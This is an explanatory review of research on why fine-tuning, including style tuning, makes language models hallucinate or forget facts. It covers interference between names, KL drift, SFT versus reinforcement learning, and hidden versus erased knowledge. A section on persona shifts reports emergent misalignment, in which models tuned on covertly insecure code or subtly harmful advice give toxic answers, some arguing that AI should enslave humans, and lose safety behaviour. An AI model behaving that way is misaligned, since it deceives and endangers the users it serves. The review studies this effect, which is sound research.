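Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. When asked about a person's occupation, a model that has stored the fact firmly can use the name to find the answer. If the fact is only weakly stored, the name helps little, and the model can lower its loss by learning which answers usually follow questions about occupations, such as "actor". Training on many obscure people therefore shifts attention away from names. The model then starts giving generic answers about other lesser-known people, even where it had stored the right answer, though firmly stored facts are less affected.

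Ghosal and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with a single attention layer. In their construction, the network gets a fact wrong when

$$a \le \frac{d}{S},$$

where $a$ is the attention on the name, $S$ is how strongly the network has stored the fact, and $d$ is a constant. A fact stored twice as strongly can withstand a fall to half as much attention. The fact itself remains in the network throughout.

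The proof doesn't settle what happens in real models, which have dozens of layers. But in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject, and trained the model on some of them in an extra round of pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the questions of one kind, such as those about degree subjects, were about people missing from the extra pretraining, the model's accuracy on that kind fell by more than half. It also lost some accuracy on other kinds. Attention to the names was lower in the models that made more errors.

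In this experiment, a small number of unknown facts did much more damage when the training set contained no known facts of the same kind. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, and less to those with similar meaning.

### The same effect in small chat models

In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, including the chat versions that people usually tune for style. The table shows the Llama chat model's percentage accuracy after training on EntityQuestions facts it already knew or on ones it didn't. Training stopped at the best point in both cases.

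| Test | Trained on unknown facts | Trained on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh EntityQuestions questions | 28.8 | 39.2 |
| The same test, with examples in the prompt | 41.0 | 41.2 |
| PopQA | 19.0 | 27.5 |
| MMLU | 69.2 | 69.5 |

The gap of about 10 points on EntityQuestions almost disappeared when the team put example questions and answers in the prompt. So the model trained on unknown facts could still produce the answers, but it was less likely to do so when asked a question without examples, which is how most users ask.

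The gap also disappeared on MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions look very different from the training examples. An owner who tested a tuned model only on MMLU would miss the damage. The table compares the two kinds of training with each other but not with the initial model, so it doesn't show the total loss.

### A habit of guessing, or interference

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then declined about four questions in ten, and its accuracy on the rest stayed at 61.8 per cent however long it trained. It got only about 36 per cent of all the questions right, compared with 43 per cent for the model that always answered. With the answers replaced, the model was no longer trained to assert things without knowledge, but the new facts were also gone from the training set, so we can't tell from this result which of the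 two had done the damage.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B that 10,000 made-up places were in various real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both sets completely, but its accuracy on facts it had known before fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names and only 2.1 points with the identifiers. Both sets gave it the same practice in asserting things it hadn't known, so that practice alone can't explain the difference.

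Replacing part of each realistic name with random characters produced intermediate losses of 7.2 and 3.8 points. The loss reached 39 points with a million realistic names but was at most 4 points with a million identifiers.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference between similar names. Inside the model, each name corresponds to a list of numbers, or vector, and similar names have similar vectors. When training teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece, it also raises the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan, by an amount proportional to

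$$\eta \, \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}}, k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the angle brackets stand for the overlap between the two vectors. One such push is tiny. Thousands of them can lift a wrong country above Italy, especially if the model wasn't very sure about Milan to begin with.

This is strong evidence that interference causes most of the loss of known facts, but weaker evidence against a habit of guessing, because the test contained only questions the model could already answer. A habit of guessing would show up mainly on questions it couldn't answer, as wrong answers in place of "I don't know". Interference and guessing could both occur in the same model.

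The team also fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 ordinary chat examples from Alpaca. Its accuracy on known facts rose at first, then fell to 2.6 points below its starting point and 7.4 points below the highest level that any of the training methods reached. The 2.6-point loss is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to tune a model at all.

### Answers longer than the model's knowledge

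Most style corpora contain whole paragraphs, and a single reply may state a dozen facts. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of such answers by asking models for biographies of 183 people and scoring them with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and calculates the percentage that are correct.

Fine-tuning the pretrained Llama-2 70B on 3,200 requests with human-written answers lowered its score from 53.1 to 44.7. The model had learned to make more claims than its knowledge supported. Correct claims per biography rose from 15.3 to 21.1, but false claims nearly doubled, from 13.5 to 26.8.

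Part of this fall may come from the test setup, because the pretrained model's prompt included five example biographies and the tuned model's didn't. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on Llama's own answers to the same requests. It scored 48.5, so the human-written answers account for about 4 of the 8 points.

In a smaller trial, Llama-2 7B wrote training biographies with and without access to a search system. The biographies scored 55.4 with search and 39.1 without it. But the model trained on the search-assisted biographies scored 35.7, while the one trained on the unaided biographies scored 37.9. The gap is small for a sample of 183 people, but most people would expect the opposite result. The more accurate biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned, and it couldn't consult the search system after training.

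Training on long answers can make a model invent facts even without this mismatch. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, trained Llama-2 7B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 detailed answers from sources such as community question-and-answer forums. They trained a second copy on the same answers, cut down to their essentials by GPT-4. Four experts compared the two models' replies. In 32.5 per cent of cases, only the model trained on the full answers invented facts to extend its reply, and in another 18 per cent, only that model got the central facts wrong.

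The experts chose from five categories, none of which was for cases where the concise model was wrong and the other was right, so these figures probably overstate the difference. Still, this is one of the few experiments that changed the length of the training answers while keeping their subject matter. It suggests that training a small model to write at length is risky, because the model learns to write as much as an expert without gaining the expert's knowledge.

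Ghosh and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors. The experts marked phrases in the replies that were false or irrelevant, and about 72 per cent of these appeared word for word in the training answers. One model gave "Hooptown U.S.A." as the longest word in English. That is a nickname for Spokane, Washington, and it appeared in a training answer about the city and its basketball tournament. Another model, asked what causes the northern lights, explained where and when to see them, as a training example had.

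The examples are convincing, but the 72 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the correct phrases also appeared in the training answers, because short, common phrases will turn up in any large set. However, the experts found that the borrowed phrases tended to come from examples about related ideas, which is harder to explain by chance.

Borrowing was more common after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. In the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA changed the probabilities mainly in the first few tokens of each sentence, with an average KL divergence of 0.48 there and 0.13 in the rest. After full fine-tuning, the figures were 1.08 and 0.59. LoRA had mostly taught the model new ways to begin a sentence, and most of the content still came from its initial training. But LoRA doesn't protect old facts when a model trains until it has memorised the new ones. In Kaplan and colleagues'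 experiments, models trained this way with LoRA forgot nearly as many old facts as fully fine-tuned models did.

### The voice arrives before the facts

If a model learns a writer's style before the writer's facts, its owner can stop training before it learns the facts. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured the learning of style and facts separately. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and an older model, GPT-2 XL, on up to a million biomedical abstracts. They also had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts, either as casual speech or rap with the facts unchanged, or in the original style with false facts.

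For two versions of the same texts in styles A and B, the model's preference for style A is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i^A) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i^B),$$

where $x_i^A$ and $x_i^B$ are the two versions of text $i$. The same subtraction with true and false versions measures the model's preference for the facts. Zhang and Wu could therefore follow both through training.

The model's preference for academic style grew quickly. It was strongest in the opening words of a text, where the model acquired most of it within the first 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. LoRA taught the style about as well as full fine-tuning, even when training less than 0.1 per cent of the parameters. The preference for true statements grew slowly and needed many more trainable parameters. A higher learning rate strengthened the style but did not help the model learn more facts.

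This is encouraging for style tuning, because a short run with a small LoRA correction should pick up most of a voice and few of the facts that come with it. The experiment used raw text and a subject with a uniform style, so the exact amounts won't carry over to every corpus. A voice that depends on long-range structure, such as how a writer withholds information in a story, may also take more training to learn than one with a distinctive vocabulary.

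### A historical novelist

Suppose someone tunes an 8-billion-parameter chat model on a historical novelist's collected works to teach it the rhythm of the prose. One book opens, "Mrs Harbottle had kept the inn at Stanmere since the year of the great frost." Stanmere is an invented village that wasn't in the model's earlier training data. If the name takes three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.01, they add about 13.8 to the loss, as much as twenty ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.5, so much of the training goes into learning the invented name.

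The damage depends on how the owner prepares the text. In a long passage, the model can copy "Stanmere" from an earlier mention, so repeated mentions add little to the loss. An owner who wants a chat model might instead turn the book into short exchanges, such as a question about who keeps the inn at Stanmere and a reply in the novelist's voice. The model then can't copy "Mrs Harbottle" from earlier text and can lower the loss only by memorising the answer. These exchanges are also worded much like TriviaQA questions, so, based on Dang and colleagues' findings, the errors should spread to such questions more easily.

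Stanmere sounds like a real English village, and realistic names were the riskier kind in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. By the same reasoning, training on science fiction whose planets have catalogue numbers would do less harm. Even 1,000 realistic names lowered their model's score by several points, though the model had memorised every one. A prolific novelist could invent that many people and places. One or two passes through the novels would probably teach the model the voice but not most of the villages, while dozens of passes would teach it both. A quiz on real English villages would detect the damage better than MMLU.

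### The kind of speaker who would write it

Pretraining text comes from millions of writers, and a model predicts it better if its predictions depend on what kind of person is writing. For example, a page that opens with a conspiracy theory probably continues with another one. Instruction tuning makes the helpful assistant the default speaker. Further training on narrow data can lower the loss by changing how the assistant handles one subject, or by making a different kind of speaker more probable on every subject.

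A small calculation shows how weak hints can add up. Let $A$ be the usual assistant, $B$ another kind of speaker and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ the training examples. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(B \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)}{P(A \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid B)}{P(d_i \mid A)},$$

if the examples are independent given the speaker. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of the assistant, and each example is twice as likely to come from the other speaker. After ten examples the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of the other speaker. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it could have a similar effect.

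The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned chat models on replies containing code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they also began to give toxic answers to general questions, including some that argued AI should enslave humans. The effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model built for programming.

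Training on secure code didn't cause emergent misalignment, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The educational comparison is more informative because a teacher and a saboteur might write the same faulty code, but only the saboteur would hide the fault from the person asking. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), covertly insecure code fits a malicious or subversive character better than a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model towards that character. The paper proposes that training may also damage the model's ability to play distinct characters at all.

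Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, at most one answer in 240 was misaligned, so the subject matter of the corpus wasn't responsible.

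The team also compared the models' internal activity using sparse autoencoders, which break it down into features that people can often interpret. After the harmful training, features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's rules became more active, while those linked to refusing requests and being an assistant became less active. Sarcasm is partly a matter of style, which hints that a mocking voice and a hostile character may be closely related in a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a "toxic persona" feature became more active when as little as 5 per cent of the training data was incorrect. A large forum corpus could easily contain that proportion of wrong answers, although a more active feature doesn't always produce bad behaviour.

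These studies counted harmful answers rather than factual errors, but the two overlap because malicious medical advice is usually also wrong. Fine-tuning that changes the character a model plays could also lower its factual score while the facts stay in the model, since a character who lies or doesn't care about the truth will give wrong answers that the assistant would have avoided. Training a model to sound warm might have a milder version of this effect if the model takes on the character of a friend who prefers not to correct people, though nobody has measured whether this explains the warm models' errors.

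Narrow fine-tuning, including fine-tuning for style, can also weaken the safety behaviour that a model learned earlier.

### Answers from the nineteenth century

A model trained to imitate a character can also pick up that character's beliefs. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training models on outdated bird names led them to behave as if they were in the nineteenth century, as Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Such a model might give the wrong number of American states or leave out a century of medicine. Tuning a model on Victorian essays could therefore produce dated answers on subjects that the essays don't discuss.

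Deliberate attempts to produce such a speaker suggest that the change is usually incomplete. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood (2025) found that a model fine-tuned on a few hundred examples of period prose could fool an automatic judge of style, but human readers could still tell its writing from real period prose. Underwood concluded that fine-tuning alone was unlikely to remove anachronism, and that a reliable historical viewpoint might require pretraining on period text.

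Even pretraining on nineteenth-century text doesn't necessarily give a model a coherent historical viewpoint, according to work by Benjamin Breen cited in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past. *Chronologic* also reports that current models caricature the period when they imitate it, with too many thees and thous and exaggeratedly pious women.

So training a model to write in the style of 1850 doesn't reliably give it the beliefs of 1850. A partial change could still be a problem for factual accuracy, because a model that only sometimes gives Victorian answers makes errors that a short test can miss. The model's owner could look for these errors by asking it, in plain modern English, about things that have changed since the corpus was written, such as the number of known planets.

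The form of the training text may determine how far a character in it influences the model's behavior. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The question-and-answer form may matter because it trains the assistant to give the villain's replies as its own, which a story about a villain doesn't do.

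But the two sets differed in authorship as well as format, and the team couldn't tell which difference mattered. Collected essays resemble the safer set in both respects, and a corpus of replies rewritten by another model resembles the riskier one. Forum threads fall in between, because people wrote them but they are mostly replies.

Reading a corpus before training helps people predict its side effects only a little. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers 64 training sets with known side effects, some more surprising than others, and asked them to predict the effects. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 per cent of the time on the same sets, so an owner who wants a warning before training would do better to have a strong model read the corpus too.

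## How fine-tuning pulls a model away from what it knew

Fine-tuning on short answers, unfamiliar reasoning or unknown facts can make a model less accurate by changing weights that the model also uses for other things. How much an update disturbs those other uses depends on the update's size and direction.

### What an update does to the old loss

Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the model's loss on text that it handled well before fine-tuning, and let $\delta$ be the list of changes that fine-tuning makes to its parameters $\theta$. If the changes are small, then

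$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, or slope, of the old loss at the starting point, and $H$ is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

After long training on the old text, a model is near a minimum of its loss on that text. The slope there is close to zero, so when fine-tuning moves the weights, most of the increase in the old loss comes from the quadratic term, which is half the curvature times the square of the step. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of 0.1 then raises the old loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.00005 in the second. Doubling the step quadruples both increases.

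A chat model's loss isn't exactly at its minimum for any one kind of text, because each stage of training shifted the model's weights a little. The slope term can therefore be negative, so training on one subject sometimes improves another.

Learning a style doesn't reduce factual accuracy if the model can do it by changing its parameters only in directions where the loss on facts is flat. Nobody can check this directly for a chat model with 8 billion parameters, because $H$ has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have looked for something easier to measure.

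### Drift in what the model writes

How far the weights move is a poor predictor of forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tried several measures of this distance on a small network, and none explained more than 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Some large changes did no harm and some small ones did, as we would expect from the quadratic term. The drift in the network's outputs predicted forgetting much better.

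The study first compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters to pick up a can. For each task they made dozens of versions, some with SFT and some with reinforcement learning that rewarded success and had no KL penalty. The SFT answers in mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1, and those in chemistry from GPT-4o. The researchers measured forgetting in the language models with six general tests, including TruthfulQA and MMLU.

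Models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while models trained to the same score on the new task with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lost a good deal of theirs. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses on other tasks.

Language models are too expensive to train thousands of times, so the team studied the problem in a small network. They first trained it to label pictures of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, which it did by naming any digit of the right parity. They then trained it further on the digits alone, in about 500 runs with each training method, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. When they plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the initial and tuned networks on the digit task, the results from all the methods fell on a single curve.

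For the miniature network, that curve had an $R^2$ of 0.96, the paper's best-known figure, meaning that the divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, the same kind of curve had an $R^2$ of 0.71, which is still a strong relationship. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates.

Correlation alone wouldn't show that drift matters more than the training method, but they also experimented with the training labels. Each digit has several correct labels, so they could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the initial network's own outputs. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network trained with reinforcement learning also did about as well as that network. So an SFT corpus can cause little forgetting if its answers are close to the model's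 own.

Shenfeld and colleagues had no explanation for why a large shift on one task should disturb an unrelated one, and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. Across its models and tasks, the correlation was 0.52 ($R^2$ of about 0.27). A 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 35 points on other tests after one kind of SFT and 29 points after another, even though the second produced the larger divergence (48, against 39). Pooling different tasks may have weakened the correlation, because divergences on a number puzzle ran as high as 1,255, far above those on multiple-choice questions, without correspondingly larger losses.

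There is also a reason to expect the link to fail sometimes. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss on an old task is at most

$$B \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\, D},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible scores, $T$ is the length of an answer in tokens and $D$ is the average divergence per token on the old task. The guarantee depends on drift on the old task, whereas *RL's Razor* measures drift on the new one. According to the same paper, limiting drift on the new task prevents forgetting only when the new data are close enough to the old.

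The bound is also very loose. If scores range from 0 to 1 and answers are 100 tokens long, a divergence of only 0.0002 per token allows a loss of 10 percentage points. A model fine-tuned to answer every question in a new voice will have diverged far more than that, so the bound doesn't rule out a large loss of accuracy.

### A toy calculation

Style tuning raises a further problem for any rule based on drift, because the training is meant to cause drift.

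Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model answers some class of questions formally and correctly 60 per cent of the time, casually and correctly 30 per cent of the time, and casually but wrongly 10 per cent of the time. Its accuracy is 90 per cent, and its owner wants only casual answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a result that covers this case. Among all the distributions that meet a yes-or-no requirement, the closest to the initial model, measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{tuned} \,\|\, \text{initial})$, comes from discarding the answers that fail the requirement and scaling up the rest in proportion. Without the formal answers, the model's accuracy is

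$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.1} = 0.75.$$

Suppose the owner fine-tunes the model on a corpus of casual answers, half of them wrong. If the model learns to match the corpus perfectly, its accuracy will be 50 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if all the answers were correct.

| Model | Accuracy | KL divergence from the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 90% | 0 |
| Casual answers, least possible change | 75% | 0.92 |
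| Casual corpus, half wrong | 50% | 1.06 |
| Casual corpus, all correct | 100% | 1.20 |

The model loses no knowledge when its accuracy falls from 90 to 75 per cent. Its casual answers were only ever 75 per cent accurate, and its more accurate formal answers had raised the average. Casual text on the web may well contain more errors, which could explain why the casual answers are less accurate. An owner can check for this effect before training by prompting the initial model to write in the new style, as the earlier experiments did with warm prompts.

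The corpus causes the further fall to 50 per cent but adds only 0.14 to the divergence, because most of the drift comes from dropping the formal answers. The most accurate tuned model has drifted furthest. KL divergence on questions like those in the corpus therefore can't distinguish a good style corpus from a bad one, though it may still predict damage to other abilities, such as mathematics.

The 100 per cent in the last row overstates how accurate a real model would be overall. A model could reach that score on questions the corpus answers, but those answers won't give it facts about anything else.

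### Forward and reverse KL

SFT and reinforcement learning can both be described as bringing the model $\pi$ closer to a target distribution $\pi^*$, but they measure the gap in opposite directions. SFT minimises the forward divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, where the target is the corpus. This divergence is large when the model assigns low probability to something in the corpus, so the model has to spread its probability over everything in the corpus.

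Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Its target is the initial model $\pi_0$, reweighted in favour of answers with a high reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

The reverse divergence is large when the model writes something that is improbable under the target. The model can keep it low by concentrating on one kind of good answer. The names can be confusing because *RL's Razor* also uses "forward" for its measure of drift, which compares the initial model with the tuned one and involves no target.

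Forward KL is usually expected to protect old knowledge, since it forces a model to cover everything. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves. Their target had two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. They first tried a model with a single hump, which started over the old one. By the time the model covered 90 per cent more of the new hump, forward KL had, as expected, lost less of its overlap with the old one than reverse KL had, 64 per cent against 70 per cent.

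It failed when the model had two humps, which is probably closer to a language model with many skills. Forward KL took probability from the old hump to cover the new target, and the overlap with the old hump fell by 12 per cent. Reverse KL moved the spare hump to the target and barely changed the old one. When the team moved the target further away, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If the SFT data contain only the new behaviour, the best possible fit gives the old behaviour zero weight. Training with reverse KL towards a target that includes the old behaviour disturbs it only where the old and new behaviours overlap, and this disturbance shrinks exponentially as the two move apart. Real SFT stops long before a perfect fit, so the SFT result shows which way training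 pushes the model, but not how far a short style run moves it.

### Whether the model has to write its own training data

Chen and colleagues then tested real chat models, training each on IFEval, MMLU or a number puzzle called Countdown. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and they kept only the correct ones. The table shows the change on the trained task and the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small gain.

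| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | Reinforcement gain | Reinforcement loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

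Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in several ways, so the team removed the differences one at a time. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference except to Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, which doesn't compare each answer's reward with the average, learned less but mostly forgot just as little. The likely cause of reinforcement learning's lower forgetting was therefore on-policy data, the text that the current model writes as it trains.

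Training on text from the initial model was not enough to prevent forgetting. The smaller models still lost between 3 and 35 points on other tests when they trained on a fixed set of their own correct answers. Most of the forgetting disappeared when two of the Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also found that a model's own wording gave little protection. When four chat models rephrased news-style documents before training on them, they mostly forgot as much as when they trained on the originals.

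These results are hard to reconcile with the pirate experiment, in which training on saved, self-written answers did almost no harm. The learning rate may explain part of the conflict, since Chen and colleagues trained their smaller models at 0.0001, twenty times the rate they used for the larger ones.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that the training settings explain much more than that. They repeated the worst case in the table, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 38.5 points after training on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched reinforcement learning on MMLU and did essentially no harm to other abilities, even though the model still hadn't written the training text itself.

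They found the same when they taught Qwen 2.5 7B to use tools. The gentler settings scored 1 point lower on the new task but 9 points higher on a set of tests of older abilities, including TruthfulQA and MMLU. An experimenter who picks the settings with the best new-task score will therefore tend to pick ones that damage older abilities. In another run, a model scored 64 per cent on tool use, which looked like a success, but it had lost most of the chemistry it had learned just before.

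This is strong evidence against the idea that SFT on another model's text must cause forgetting. On-policy training still has an advantage, because it works across a wider range of settings. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for SFT on self-written answers. The model forgot less but never caught up on the new task, even after ten passes. The smaller batches probably matter here, since they allow more updates in each pass.

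The idea that drift causes forgetting remains fairly plausible despite this dispute, because gentle SFT presumably causes less drift. The result is encouraging for style tuning because models pick up most of a voice early in training, so an owner has little reason to use the aggressive settings needed to gain the last point on a new task.

### Erased, or only harder to reach

A lower score after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model has lost a fact or only stopped using it.

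In 2024 Suhas Kotha and colleagues proposed a way in which a model could keep its knowledge but stop using it. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, a language model works out from the prompt which of many tasks it should perform, and fine-tuning makes it infer the wrong one. In symbols,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{answer} \mid t, \text{prompt}),$$

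where $t$ runs over the tasks. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time when it treats a prompt as a quiz question and 50 per cent when it treats it as friendly conversation. If fine-tuning reduces the share of questions that it treats as a quiz from 90 to 30 per cent, its accuracy falls from 86 to 62 per cent. Its ability at each task is unchanged, and a prompt that makes the quiz unmistakable should restore the score. Kotha and colleagues reported that carefully chosen prompts could do this.

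If a prompt fails to restore a fact, that is only weak evidence that the model has lost it, because a better prompt might have worked. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a more decisive test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

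Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 updates. To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues trained the damaged model for one pass on questions about half of the original people, then tested it on the other half. The people were invented, so training on one half could not teach the model the birthdays of the other half, and the score would have stayed near zero if the facts were gone. Instead, it rose to almost 100 per cent early in the new training and was 96 per cent at the end, which means only about 4 points of the loss were real erasure.

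The owner of a style-tuned model could adapt this test by collecting questions that the initial model answered correctly, training the tuned model briefly on half of them, and testing it on the other half. The initial model should get the same training, because practice at quizzes may raise any model's score. The remaining gap between the two models on the test half is the best available estimate of what the tuned model has lost. Real facts are harder to separate from one another than invented ones, so a little of the recovery may come from relearning.

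### How facts become hidden

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how so many facts can vanish at once and survive. Kaplan and colleagues had traced forgetting to the overlap between similar names. Palit and colleagues add that all questions of the same form overlap, since "The hometown of X is" looks much the same whoever X may be. In their simplified model, each update moves the internal state of every old fact by roughly

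$$-\eta\, \alpha\, \bar{\delta},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\alpha$ is the overlap that all the facts share and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error on the new facts. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the errors agree, and the old facts move together towards that part. The model then favours the new answers even for old questions. But the old facts have kept their positions relative to each other, so the information that tells them apart is still there.

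Besides this shared shift, each old fact drifts a little in its own direction. These small drifts build up slowly and do lasting damage.

A small transformer trained on invented biographies behaved as the theory predicts. Its recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly declined. Recall recovered once the model had learned the new facts individually, because the shared shift had then begun to interfere with those facts too. Subtracting the average change from the model's outputs eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline.

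They found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, after training it on facts about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities. Its recall of facts it already knew fell, then later recovered. When the new facts were about real products, recall never recovered. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the shared shift kept helping the model predict the new facts, and further training didn't reverse it. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored recall of most of the hidden facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

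This may describe style tuning accurately, though nobody has tested it. Every example in a narrow stylistic corpus has the same voice, so the updates should have much in common, and the shared part stays useful until training ends. If so, any facts it hides would stay hidden even with longer training.

A shared shift can't be the full explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how their models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after tuning, using a score that should ignore any movement common to all the paragraphs. A score of 1 means that the two models relate the paragraphs to each other in the same way. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning but only 0.56 after SFT, so SFT had rearranged the representations as well as shifting them. This fits better with some lasting damage than with none, though it doesn't prove that the model lost any facts.

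Fine-tuning also seems to disturb the most recent training first. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, models trained on invented news lost the most in mathematics, programming and instruction-following, the abilities that chat training had improved most. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 25 points in mathematics, but only 5 on a harder version of MMLU and 2 on a set of difficult science questions. Facts come mainly from pretraining, so they may be more likely to survive fine-tuning than the habits of correcting users and admitting ignorance, which come largely from chat training.

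### How much training it takes

Lower learning rates usually cause less forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught Spanish to English-language models with 6 million parameters, and stopped training each one when it reached the same level of Spanish. The models trained at lower rates had forgotten less English. Below a certain rate, halving the rate doubled the number of updates without reducing forgetting any further. Palit and colleagues also found that a higher rate deepened the collapse, so part of the extra forgetting at high rates may be recoverable.

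Ren and colleagues report an exception, in which a lower learning rate reduced the score more. After one pass through a set of worked solutions, Qwen3-14B-Base fell from 94 to 79 per cent on a TruthfulQA measure at a learning rate of 0.00005, and to 62 per cent at 0.00001. The run at the lower rate may have stopped during the temporary dip that they describe elsewhere, although a second pass raised the score only to 64 per cent. They also started from a pretrained model rather than a chat model, so the result may not apply to style tuning. Still, it is a reason to measure the effect of a low learning rate instead of assuming that it is safe.

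In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics for up to 16 passes. The model tended to forget more the longer it trained, and programming examples caused more forgetting than mathematics. Mathematical web pages written largely in English sentences caused the least, which suggests that text close to the model's earlier training is safer, and that most prose styles are too. The size of the training set also matters. When Palit and colleagues used four times as many invented people, the collapse in OLMo was deeper and lasted longer.

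A typical style run is small by these standards. Two passes through 5,000 replies of 200 tokens each come to 2 million tokens, compared with 73 million for one pass through the programming examples used by Biderman and colleagues.

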